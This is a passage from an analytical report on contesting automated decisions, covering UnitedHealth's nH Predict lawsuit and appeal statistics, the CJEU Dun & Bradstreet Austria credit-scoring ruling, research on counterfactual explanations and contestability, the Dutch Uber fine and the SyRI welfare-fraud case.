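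Evidence from the other insurers doesn't isolate the tool's effect either. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, but its denials for long-term hospitals rose after it held training sessions for its reviewers. The subcommittee found the figures troubling whether they resulted from predictive technology or human discretion, and it did not claim that nH Predict had caused the increase.

Lokken's case also falls outside these rates, which count refusals to admit patients. He was already in rehabilitation when his coverage ended. Some evidence suggests coordinators also used the tool for admissions. A presentation from January 2022 describes a coordinator completing nH Predict to find the best placement for a patient still in hospital. The company says coordinators stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023, which implies they had used it before then.

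### What appeals reveal about 100,000 denials

The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 denials would go unreviewed.

The widely quoted claim that the AI has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit, which bases it on these reversals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The figure describes the outcome of appeals, not the accuracy of the tool's predictions. Even if the tool correctly predicted that patients like Lokken stay 19 days on average, the insurer could still be wrong to stop paying for him on day 19.

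The 90% figure also shouldn't be applied to the other 99,800 denials, because people who appeal are not a random sample. A family is more likely to appeal if the patient plainly can't walk and the doctor offers to write a letter. Someone who was ready to go home has little reason to appeal. That would make the error rate among the other denials lower than 90%. But the sickest patients and those without relatives may be the least able to appeal, which would push the rate up.

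If every reversal corrected a mistake, the number of wrong denials could be from 180 to 99,980. Even a 1% error rate among the unappealed denials would mean 998 mistakes, more than five times as many as the appeals corrected.

Better figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), in which the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examines requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 companies reviewed covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). Patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

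| Per 100,000 denials | Plaintiffs' figures | Inspector general's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 200 | 18,000 |
| Reversals | 180 | 17,100 |
| Denials upheld on appeal | 20 | 900 |
| Denials without an appeal | 99,800 | 82,000 |

The share of denials that were appealed was 90 times as high in the inspector general's figures as the one in 500 claimed by the plaintiffs. The two numbers cover different decisions and dates, so both could be right, but the plaintiffs' claim needs confirmation. The inspector general's figures are stronger evidence of a problem because they show that insurers reversed at least 17% of all denials, while the plaintiffs' figures establish only 0.18%. Neither set of figures shows whether the other denials were correct.

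A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. The patient may have sent in new records, or the insurer may have found it cheaper to pay than to argue. But insurers don't always give in, and they reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term acute care, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

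naviHealth had a worse record than its competitors. It denied 14% of requests for nursing facilities, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth’s $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* presents this as a finding about companies using the algorithm. But the inspector general compared contractors, not decisions made with and without nH Predict. If the company is telling the truth, coordinators had stopped using the tool for admissions a year before these denials.

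naviHealth's denial rates were far higher for two kinds of care where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict at all. They were 73% for long-term hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, as Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. So naviHealth can apparently deny a lot of care without the tool, and removing it might not solve the problem.

The inspector general could not determine whether the denials were appropriate and plans to examine a sample of case files, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*. A random sample would avoid the problem with appeals. If independent doctors reviewed 400 randomly chosen unappealed denials and found 80 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 20%, give or take four percentage points. The doctors would need the patients' medical records but wouldn't need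 to know anything about the software.

Patients can win an appeal without knowing how nH Predict works, because the appeal is about whether they need the care. A doctor can show that a patient still can't climb stairs, whereas Glenn Rodríguez could not show that his COMPAS score was wrong without knowing how its inputs were weighted. For individual patients, the main obstacle was probably the effort of appealing while ill. Secrecy was more of an obstacle to outsiders trying to see the pattern of denials.

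### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern UnitedHealth's contracts with its members, which state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions on insurance claims. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, not on whether they were medically right.

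The two sides then fought over discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each has to give the other its evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to produce:

- documents about how nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its developers designed it to replace physicians' decisions
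- the names of the people who developed it
- documents and messages that discuss or analyse the tool
- policies and training materials for nursing facility claims, going back to January 2017
- records of the company's internal AI Review Board concerning the tool, and the names of the board's members
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who make recommendations about this care
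- documents about the savings that UnitedHealth expected on care after hospital when it bought naviHealth
- documents about government investigations into its use of AI for these claims.

UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because the judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The company had argued that the request was irrelevant and burdensome, so this part of the ruling didn't depend on trade secrecy, the defence that Northpointe used for COMPAS.

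The exclusion makes sense for a contract case. If physicians were approving whatever the tool predicted, emails and staff targets would show this better than source code. But the plaintiffs could win or lose without anyone outside the company testing whether the predictions were accurate.

ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the discovery material won't be publicly available, although some insights may come out during the litigation. The early records could still help settle the question that the Senate figures left open, because they cover two and a half years before UnitedHealthcare began using the tool.

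### The case since the order

By August 2026, the parties were arguing about damages. The plaintiffs claim that members paid too much for their insurance because they didn't get the professional review UnitedHealth had promised. On 10 August, the company asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) responds that the request came more than a year after the deadline. Expert reports were still to come, and the plaintiffs had yet to ask to represent all affected members. The court had not yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians.

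Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar class action. In letters dated 15 July 2026, two senators also questioned UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS about their denials, according to LeadingAge's *Senators Query MA Plans on PAC Prior Authorization Denials*.

UnitedHealth has reviewed its own medical policies, which help determine whether it approves care. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, reports that the audit found minor issues with how the insurer develops these policies but did not evaluate how staff apply them, which is what the lawsuit is about.

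### Testing graduated disclosure

Cofone uses nH Predict as his main example of how organisations could disclose more without publishing their code. They would first disclose how many people in each relevant group they approved or refused, and then how the system's errors are distributed. More sensitive material would go only to auditors and regulators. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a related paper by Cofone and Strandburg, proposes that large differences between groups or lopsided errors should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut.

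Outcome figures would have given an early warning only if UnitedHealthcare had published them by type of care. In 2022, it denied requests for post-hospital care at about three times its overall rate, so a single total would have hidden much of the increase. Separate figures would have let anyone see the denial rate for this care rise from 10.9% to 16.3% once the 2021 data were complete. That could have been around the time Lokken broke his leg, more than two years before the Senate report. The subcommittee recommended that the government collect these figures by type of care, and the inspector general also wants to know which contractor handled each request.

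To include patients like Lokken in their reports, insurers would have to state when they stopped paying for stays already under way and how close those dates were to the predicted ones. If coverage usually ended within a day of the predicted date, staff might be following the tool too closely, or the tool might be accurate. An auditor could check by running the tool silently, as hospitals did with the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm, and comparing its predictions, which reviewers would not see, with how long patients stayed.

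An insurer's mix of errors is harder to measure, because appeals reveal only mistaken denials. A patient whose insurer pays for ten unnecessary days has no reason to appeal. Any insurer judged only by appeals will therefore seem to err toward denial. To find out whether it does, independent doctors would have to review a sample of approvals as well.

These figures can't show whether nH Predict estimates how long patients need care or how long insurers used to pay for it. If many of the six million past patients went home because their coverage ended, the tool could have learned from those decisions and recommended similar stays for new patients. This would resemble the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma, which also came from data that reflected how patients had been treated. Checking for it requires information about the training data, which the Minnesota order lets UnitedHealth withhold.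 Cofone praises the order for matching disclosure to its purpose, which was to settle a contract dispute rather than to evaluate the tool.

To find out whether a change to the software made the predicted stays shorter in 2021, an investigator would need its earlier versions, or at least a record of what changed. If someone had entered Lokken's injuries incorrectly, his family would need the tool's rules to work out how many days he lost because of the mistake. Alternatively, the company could rerun the tool with the correct information and show them both results without giving them any code.

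## Credit scores and the European right to an explanation

The patients suing UnitedHealth can get only the documents about nH Predict that their contract claims require. In the European Union, people can ask, without suing first, how a company reached an automated decision about them. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. One of the most important court cases about this right began with a phone contract for €10 a month.

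### A refused phone contract in Austria

An Austrian mobile operator refused to give a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract because of her credit standing. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good, which makes the refusal hard to understand.

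CK asked Dun & Bradstreet for the logic behind the assessment so that she could understand the calculation and, if necessary, correct it, according to Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025). The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The company gave her only a limited explanation and objected that the rest was a trade secret, according to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*.

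An Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR by neither providing the information nor properly explaining why it couldn't. The ruling was final, but CK had to go to court again to get it enforced. The second court wasn't sure what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her in practice, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. Newman (2025) reports in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria must explain automated profiling ‘procedures’* that nobody had previously asked EU judges how to resolve a conflict between this right of access and a company's right to protect its automated profiling.

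### Whether a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Where such decisions are allowed, the person normally has at least the right to have a human step in, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it when offering or refusing a contract. The court rejected the argument that credit agencies decide nothing because they only supply a score and leave the choice to the lender or phone company. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes this as a broad understanding of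 the word "decision".

Without that ruling, CK might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet could have said that it hadn't refused her anything, and the operator that it didn't know how Dun & Bradstreet calculated its scores.

### What the company has to explain

The CJEU answered the Austrian judges on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of their personal data it used and how. One suitable way is to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation.

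Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm alone isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, summarises the judgment as requiring detailed information on "the data and formulas", but the press release doesn't mention a duty to disclose formulas. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the judgment as requiring an explanation instead of disclosure of the algorithm. That seems closer to what the court meant, though the algorithm's inadequacy as an explanation doesn't mean a company may always keep it secret.

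The words "actually applied" seem to rule out using a second model to explain a black box's decisions after the fact. Rudin objects that such an explanation may give reasons that the black box never used.

The CJEU also changed who decides what a company can keep secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's protected data has to give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person gets to see. Austria had a provision that generally ruled out access when it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies the provision as section 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act.

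The judges in Loomis, by contrast, accepted that COMPAS's weights were secret and ruled without seeing them. The CJEU's approach at least requires someone outside the company to look at what it wants to withhold. Whether this helps depends on that person's expertise. A judge who receives several hundred pages about a scoring model may be no better able than CK to tell whether they contain a real secret.

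The EU's AI Act adds a similar right in Article 86. If an organisation such as the phone operator uses a high-risk AI system in a significant decision about someone, that person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated. The Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The right was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which now begin on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, so a refused customer will probably have to wait until then to use it.

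### Whether the explanation would help CK correct a mistake

Errors at several points could have led to the refusal, and the explanation the court requires helps more with some than with others.

Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had recorded another person's unpaid bill under CK's name. The company would have to tell her what data it used, so she would see the entry. It would also have to explain how it used the data, so she could connect the mistake to her score, which Glenn Rodríguez couldn't do with his. If the company told her that her score would have been high enough without the unpaid bill, she would have a strong case.

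Now suppose the data were right but the model rated everyone on her street as a bad risk because a few neighbours had defaulted. The explanation might tell her that her address had counted against her, but not whether people on her street default more often than others. She would need the model's error rates to find that out, and the press release mentions no requirement for the company to provide them.

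The operator could also have made the mistake. If CK's score was good, the operator may have set its threshold too high or looked up the wrong customer. In that case, even a perfect explanation of the score from Dun & Bradstreet would not tell CK why she was refused a phone contract.

### Three decisions about one loan applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues try to define what a person would have to show to get an automated decision overturned. They start from the lender's aim, which is to lend to people who will repay. A bank can't know in advance who will, so it estimates each person's chance of repaying from facts such as salary and debts, and lends to anyone whose chance is above some threshold. This can lead to two kinds of mistake. The estimate can be wrong, or it can be correct and the bank can still turn down someone who would have repaid, since some people with a low chance of repaying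 do repay.

Suppose a bank aims to lend to people with a better than 50% chance of repaying, and judges them only by their savings as a percentage of the loan. Suppose also that the true chance of repaying equals that percentage, so 20 out of 100 people with savings worth 20% of the loan would repay. The bank doesn't know this, and its model estimates twice the true chance for anyone with savings of up to 50% of the loan.

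An applicant has savings worth 20% of the loan, and she happens to be one of the 20 who would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions about her:

| Decision | Rule | For this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The one the truth warrants ("normatively correct") | Lend if y = 1, meaning that she would repay | Lend |
| The one her features warrant ("epistemically correct") | Lend if p(x) > τ | 20% is below 50%, so refuse |
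| The actual decision | Lend if p̂(x̃) > τ | 40% is below 50%, so refuse |

Here τ (tau) is the bank's threshold and x is the applicant's features, in this case her savings. The true share of people with those features who repay is p(x). The bank has only the model's estimate of that share, p̂, and the features in its records, x̃, which may contain mistakes.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the one in the first row, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the one in the second. The bank's refusal of the applicant is normatively contestable because she would have repaid, but not epistemically contestable, because a bank that knew only her savings and the true odds would also have refused her.

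In this scheme, a decision is "normatively correct" if it fits what the bank itself is trying to do, whether or not it is fair. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this standard because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank is more likely to give in to an argument based on its own principles. They accept that a decision can also be wrong because it discriminates, but they leave that problem to other researchers. Their choice of standard limits how much the theory can help someone who objects to the bank's principles.

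### A counterfactual finds an error in the wrong place

The bank now gives the applicant a counterfactual explanation: "With savings of 26%, you would have been approved." This is true because the model's estimate for such a person is 52%.

She finds this absurd. Somebody with almost the same savings gets a loan and she doesn't, although the two of them are about equally likely to repay. She is right that the bank has made a mistake, since people with 20% and 26% should get the same decision:

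| Savings | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Decision the features warrant | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 26% | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Lend |

But the mistake is in the second row, because the bank should have refused the other person too. If the bank fixed the model, the applicant would still not get her loan.

Suppose instead that people with savings of 20% and 26% both had a 60% chance of repaying. Both should then get a loan, so this time the refusal is the mistake. The model hasn't changed, so the bank would give the applicant the same explanation, and she can't tell from it which situation she is in.

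Freiesleben and colleagues call this "somewhere contestability". The model makes a wrong decision somewhere near the applicant, but not necessarily in her own case. They don't think this is enough to overturn a refusal, because most models make a mistake somewhere.

They also trained a decision tree on real records of 1,000 German borrowers and searched the refused applicants for the one closest to an approval. The model had refused that applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a larger one of 1,382. Almost anyone would take this as proof that something was wrong with the model.

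The decision tree had no limit on its size, and it was right about 68% of the borrowers held back for testing. Since 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. A tree limited to three levels of questions, which a person could read, got 73% right. The larger tree clearly had a problem, but the explanation doesn't show whether it was wrong to refuse the smaller loan or should have refused the larger one as well. The example is also extreme, since the researchers picked the closest case they could find.

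Other common explanations do no better. LIME, for example, fits a straight line to a model's predictions around one person, which shows whether each factor raises or lowers the estimate. Suppose that above savings of 50%, the imaginary bank's model lowers its estimate by two points for each extra point of savings. LIME would show that saving more makes an applicant look riskier, which is backwards. But the bank would still make the right decision for everyone with savings near 60%, even though the estimates are wrong. For someone with savings of exactly 60%, the model's estimate is 80% and the true chance is 60%. Both are above the threshold, so the bank should lend, and it does.

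All this assumes that applicants can judge what is absurd, and sometimes they can't. A bank may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old very differently even if they are otherwise alike, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. An unusually high income can also accompany unstable self-employment, which makes repayment less likely.

The CJEU wants explanations that let people understand and challenge a decision, and it suggests telling them how different data would have changed the result. But if Freiesleben and colleagues are right, a company could follow that suggestion truthfully and still leave the person with no grounds for a challenge. They conclude that such explanations alone don't satisfy the Article 22 right to contest a decision.

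### Three grounds for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think could justify a reversal.

The first is a difference in predictions for the applicant across the Rashomon set, the many models that are about equally accurate. A bank ends up with one model from this set through training choices that could have gone another way, some of them purely random.

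Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, and 70 of them refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If her features warrant a loan, 70 models are wrong about her. If they warrant a refusal, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general, the chance is at least as high as the smaller of the two shares:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

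The bank would have to draw the models without looking at the applicant's case. Otherwise, it could pick ones whose results match its decision.

This is a good reason for a bank to look at her application again, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than it first appears. The 30% is the chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. If the 70 models are right, so is the bank. The formula also doesn't determine how much disagreement should be enough. An even split would make the decision look arbitrary, but it's less clear what a bank should do about a 90 to 10 split. The bank might also have a good reason to prefer its own model, as Freiesleben and colleagues allow.

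Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is right. If all 100 models learned from the same misleading records, they could all make the same mistake, as the pneumonia models apparently did with asthma. The formula would then give a minimum chance of zero.

The second ground is a wrong feature value, and it's the easiest to defend. Suppose the bank overlooked the applicant's second account, and her savings are actually worth 60% of the loan. With the right figure, the model's estimate is 80% and she gets the loan. To turn her down anyway, the bank would have to argue that its model can't be trusted, in which case it shouldn't have used the model to refuse her.

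To let people use this ground, Freiesleben and colleagues want them to see the data on record and have "what-if" access, meaning they could run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose. Rodríguez could then have entered the right answer and seen his new score without knowing any of the model's weights.

The third ground is evidence the model did not use. A student accused of cheating can show her professor handwritten notes and earlier drafts, which a cheating detector would not have used. Similarly, the loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better job. Suppose 10 of the 100 people with savings of 20% have such a contract and 7 of those 10 would repay. Their chance of repaying is 70%, so the bank should lend to them by its own rule.

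Taking the contracts into account also reduces the bank's mistakes. If it refuses all 100 people, it wrongly turns away the 20 who would repay. If it lends only to the 10 with contracts, 3 of them default and it wrongly turns away 13 of the other 90, making 16 mistakes instead of 20. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes if the bank knows the true odds both with and without that evidence.

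Real banks don't know those odds, because no bank has repayment statistics for every document an applicant might bring. An employee would have to judge how much the contract matters. Applicants also choose what to submit. Someone with a new job will mention it, while someone who has just lost one probably won't, so a bank that accepts every letter without question could make more mistakes than before. These problems are a reason to have a skilled person review the evidence, which makes the third ground more expensive than the others.

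Cost is also the obvious objection to the whole proposal, since banks would have to train and check many models, answer queries and read letters. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a company can't afford to let people contest its decisions, perhaps it should not automate them. They argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to all three kinds of evidence, since under it people can express their point of view and companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The CJEU's press release supports part of this reading, which is their own, because people must be able to find out which data a company used, but it doesn't mention training extra models.

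### Letting people ask their own questions

Counterfactual explanations became popular largely because of a 2017 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who argued that companies could provide them without opening the black box. They thought that counterfactuals, by revealing the key variables behind a decision, would help people contest it and plan for the next one.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, take this defence seriously. Counterfactuals are easy to produce, work with any model and don't require knowledge of statistics. Psychologists have found that between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about what might have happened differently. Counterfactuals therefore have an advantage over methods that give people a table of numbers they can't interpret.

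Huang and Grote define contestability as having enough information to support a demand that a decision be revoked, and they doubt that counterfactual explanations usually provide it. Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find errors in the data or the computation.

Part of the difficulty is that the company's software selects which change to report. It normally looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which may have nothing to do with the mistake. Huang and Grote propose a "multi-shot" approach, in which people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. In practice, this is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want, because both proposals keep counterfactuals and let the applicant choose which ones to test.

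The number of questions a person needs depends on what else she knows. One question is enough if she has a copy of the bank's record and can see the wrong entry, but if she doesn't know what the bank recorded, she could use up all her questions on correct entries. She therefore needs access to the record before she starts asking questions.

A company might fear that such questions would reveal its model, and for a short formula they would. The imaginary bank takes off points for a missed payment, high debts and a new job, so a customer could work out its whole rule from four questions that return a score. One question would give the starting score, and each of the other three would show how many points one problem takes off. A model with hundreds of inputs is much harder to copy this way, though many customers could pool their answers. Returning only "approved" or "refused" would reveal less,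 and would usually be enough for someone who wants to know whether a correction changes the result.

Huang and Grote describe philosophers who see a double standard in the demand for explanations, because people expect more transparency from algorithms than from officials or shop assistants, who often can't explain their decisions very well either. The objection has some merit. A loan officer who refuses an applicant after an interview may not know how much her nervousness influenced him. But she can tell him he has the wrong file, and he can look at it again on the spot. If software refuses her, she can't get the decision checked this way unless the bank has set up some way for her to reach a person or rerun the calculation. Asking for that only restores an option she had with the loan officer.

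### Contestability by design

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) argue in *Contestable AI by Design* that developers should plan for such challenges from the start. They call a system contestable by design if it responds to human intervention at every stage, from the first plans to everyday use. Drawing on earlier research, they recommend features such as explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. They also recommend organisational practices, including quality checks after deployment and oversight by third parties.

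For a credit check like CK's, this could mean that the refusal letter lists the data the agency used and names an employee who can change the result. The employee would need permission to depart from the score and enough time to look at the case. If successful challenges showed that several customers had somebody else's debts on their files, the agency could look for a fault in how it matches names and correct the files of people who never complained.

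The framework collects proposals from other research, so it isn't evidence that systems built this way make fewer mistakes. An organisation could also easily comply with it only on paper. An employee who has two minutes per case and a target for how often to agree with the software will probably agree with it. UnitedHealth's coordinators reportedly worked under a similar constraint, because they had to keep close to the predicted length of stay.

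### The Dutch fine against Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers' accounts without any human involvement. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, but the complaint came from France. The human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed it in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French authority, which worked on the case with the Dutch one.

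Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. The Dutch authority found that nobody at Uber took part in these decisions, and that the decisions significantly affected drivers because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything on the platform. The decisions dated from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

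The fine supports the right to contest only indirectly, though it is often described as a victory for that right. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber breached the ban on solely automated decisions and the duty to tell people about them. It does not report a separate finding that Uber denied drivers a way to appeal, but drivers who don't know that software blocked them have little chance of arguing that it made a mistake. The ban also has exceptions, such as when the person consents or a contract requires an automated decision. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that two of the three exceptions explicitly require the company to let people contest the decision with a human. British law has given companies a broader ground for automating decisions since 2025, but those that rely on it must still offer human review.

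Uber disputes the findings and has appealed. It says that most suspensions were short, that a human was always involved in permanent ones, that drivers could appeal, and that it gave up the practices years ago. It also considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one of the two reasons for blocking drivers, so it doesn't show how many people the software affected. The disagreement over permanent suspensions is more important. If an employee clicked a button each time the software recommended removing a driver, the courts may have to decide whether that counts as a human decision.

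The fine is about 1.9% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which should get the attention of other companies that use software to manage workers. However, it came six years after the complaint and about four years after the period it covers, and it doesn't restore any driver's account.

Some drivers had got a quicker result by suing. In April 2021, a court in Amsterdam told Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver (Butler, 2021, *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process*, the Guardian). The British drivers argued that Uber had accused them of fraud because of mistaken information from its technology and had not given them proper evidence. The court ruled against Uber because it had based the decisions solely on automated processing. The drivers could therefore win without showing how the software had reached its conclusion or where it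 had gone wrong.

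## Two Dutch welfare fraud systems, one secret and one open

The drivers Uber blocked at least knew something had happened, because they could no longer work. The Dutch government could flag people as possible benefit cheats for up to two years without telling them, unless they asked. It did this with SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication), which compared records from different agencies to find signs of fraud. A court struck down the legislation behind SyRI in 2020, largely because the state would not reveal how the system worked. Around the same time, Amsterdam was developing a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and the city let journalists examine the code.

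### How SyRI selected people

The Hague District Court (2020) describes how SyRI worked. A group of public bodies, such as a city, the tax office and a benefits agency, asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI on their records. A foundation merged the files and replaced names and addresses with codes. Software then compared the coded records with a risk model, a set of indicators that were each worth points, with rarer indicators worth more. If the total for a person, company or address reached a cut-off, the foundation restored the name and passed the case to government analysts, who decided whether to issue a risk report. The report marked someone as worth investigating, but it could not be the only basis for a penalty.

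The law let SyRI use 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, debts, pensions and housing. The judges found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that didn't qualify.

SyRI grew out of earlier projects. In one that began in 2005, officials used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situations of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised this, a government investigation service set up a separate environment for linking records, known as the "black box".

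The state disclosed the data categories, the order of the steps and a few examples of indicators. During the lawsuit, it also explained the points and the cut-off in general terms. It withheld the full list of indicators, the points for each, the evidence that the indicators worked, and the data used in any particular project. It announced each project in the government gazette, but had no duty to inform the people whose records it used.

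### What the judges could not check

Several civil society groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning. The state replied that SyRI merely compared existing facts using "a simple decision tree". If that was true, an ordinary person could have followed the tree on paper, and SyRI was opaque only because the state kept it secret.

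The judges could not tell who was right, because the state had given them neither the model nor any other information they could verify. They called this "a deliberate choice of the State". They were willing to assume that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law allowed it.

The Hague court ruled against SyRI, whereas the judges in the Loomis case had allowed a secret score with written warnings, though they didn't know how it worked either. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may intrude on people's private lives only as far as necessary. The court could not conclude that SyRI met this standard without knowing whether its indicators were valid, so it held that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It also objected that no independent body reviewed a project in advance to decide whether all the data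 was needed.

The secrecy made it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, and it prevented anyone from ruling out discrimination. The state had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas, which can make such places look worse than they are. If 3% of households in each of two neighbourhoods break the rules, and officials check 1,000 households in one and 100 in the other, they will find about 30 offenders in the first and 3 in the second. The court objected that nobody could check whether the safeguards prevented discrimination, though it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The analysts looked for false alarms, but their method was also secret.

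Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty and human rights, had warned the court about the threat to the poorest people, and he called the ruling a "clear victory", according to the American Society of International Law. But the ruling was limited. The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government should use new technology against it. They did not ban risk profiles, and they left open whether other legal safeguards could make up for keeping a model secret. They also refused to order the state to publish SyRI's models. The state did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, so the case ended SyRI without making its models public.

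Few of the people in SyRI's files could have brought such a case. Two individuals joined the lawsuit, but the court declared their claims inadmissible. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) argues that litigation is often the only effective way to open automated decision-making to the public, and that few groups outside professional campaign organisations have the money and expertise to litigate.

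### When secrecy stops people from gaming a fraud check

The state said it kept the model secret because people could adapt their behaviour if they knew the indicators. By Cofone's test, that is a danger only if people can easily change what an indicator measures without changing the trait it is meant to predict. Fraud detection is more likely than credit scoring to meet these conditions. An agency usually can't observe fraud directly, so it looks for traces, and someone committing fraud may be able to remove a trace without stopping the fraud.

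The first indicator in this table is a guess at how officials could have used the water figures. The others come from the government's examples of possible signs of fraud.

| Indicator | How a cheat could avoid it | Is gaming a danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little water used at a registered home | Leave a tap running | Yes |
| Several vehicles registered to one person in a short time | Register them in relatives' names | Yes, if the relatives agree |
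| A bank balance that grows very fast within a year | Keep the money in cash | Yes, though cash is less convenient |
| A bank account that the tax office knows about but the welfare office doesn't | Declare it to the welfare office | No, because the cheat has become honest |
| Welfare as a single person, but a health care allowance for a married couple | Claim to be single in both places | Yes, if nobody checks the claim |

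The answer depends largely on who controls the record. If the tax office learns about the account directly from the bank, the welfare recipient can avoid a mismatch only by declaring the account or closing it. If the tax office relies on his own tax return, he can leave the account out of both the return and his welfare form. An indicator that compares two statements by the same person is therefore easier to game than one that compares a statement with an independent record.

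Nobody can change their date of birth to avoid suspicion, and moving to another neighbourhood is expensive. If SyRI gave points for such characteristics, publishing them would have done little to help cheats, but it would have let the public see whether the state was treating certain groups as suspects.

The state had a better reason to hide the exact points and the cut-off. If one indicator was worth four points, another was worth three and the cut-off was six, a cheat who knew the scoring could get under the cut-off by removing just one trace. Someone wrongly flagged doesn't need those numbers as badly as Glenn Rodríguez needed the COMPAS weights. Once officials tell her they flagged her because three cars are registered in her name, she can show that she sold two.

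The concern that people would game the model also doesn't justify hiding the results. The agencies had to tell the minister what came of each risk report, and the minister had to use this feedback to evaluate the model. The state could have published how many reports led to proof of fraud without helping anyone cheat.

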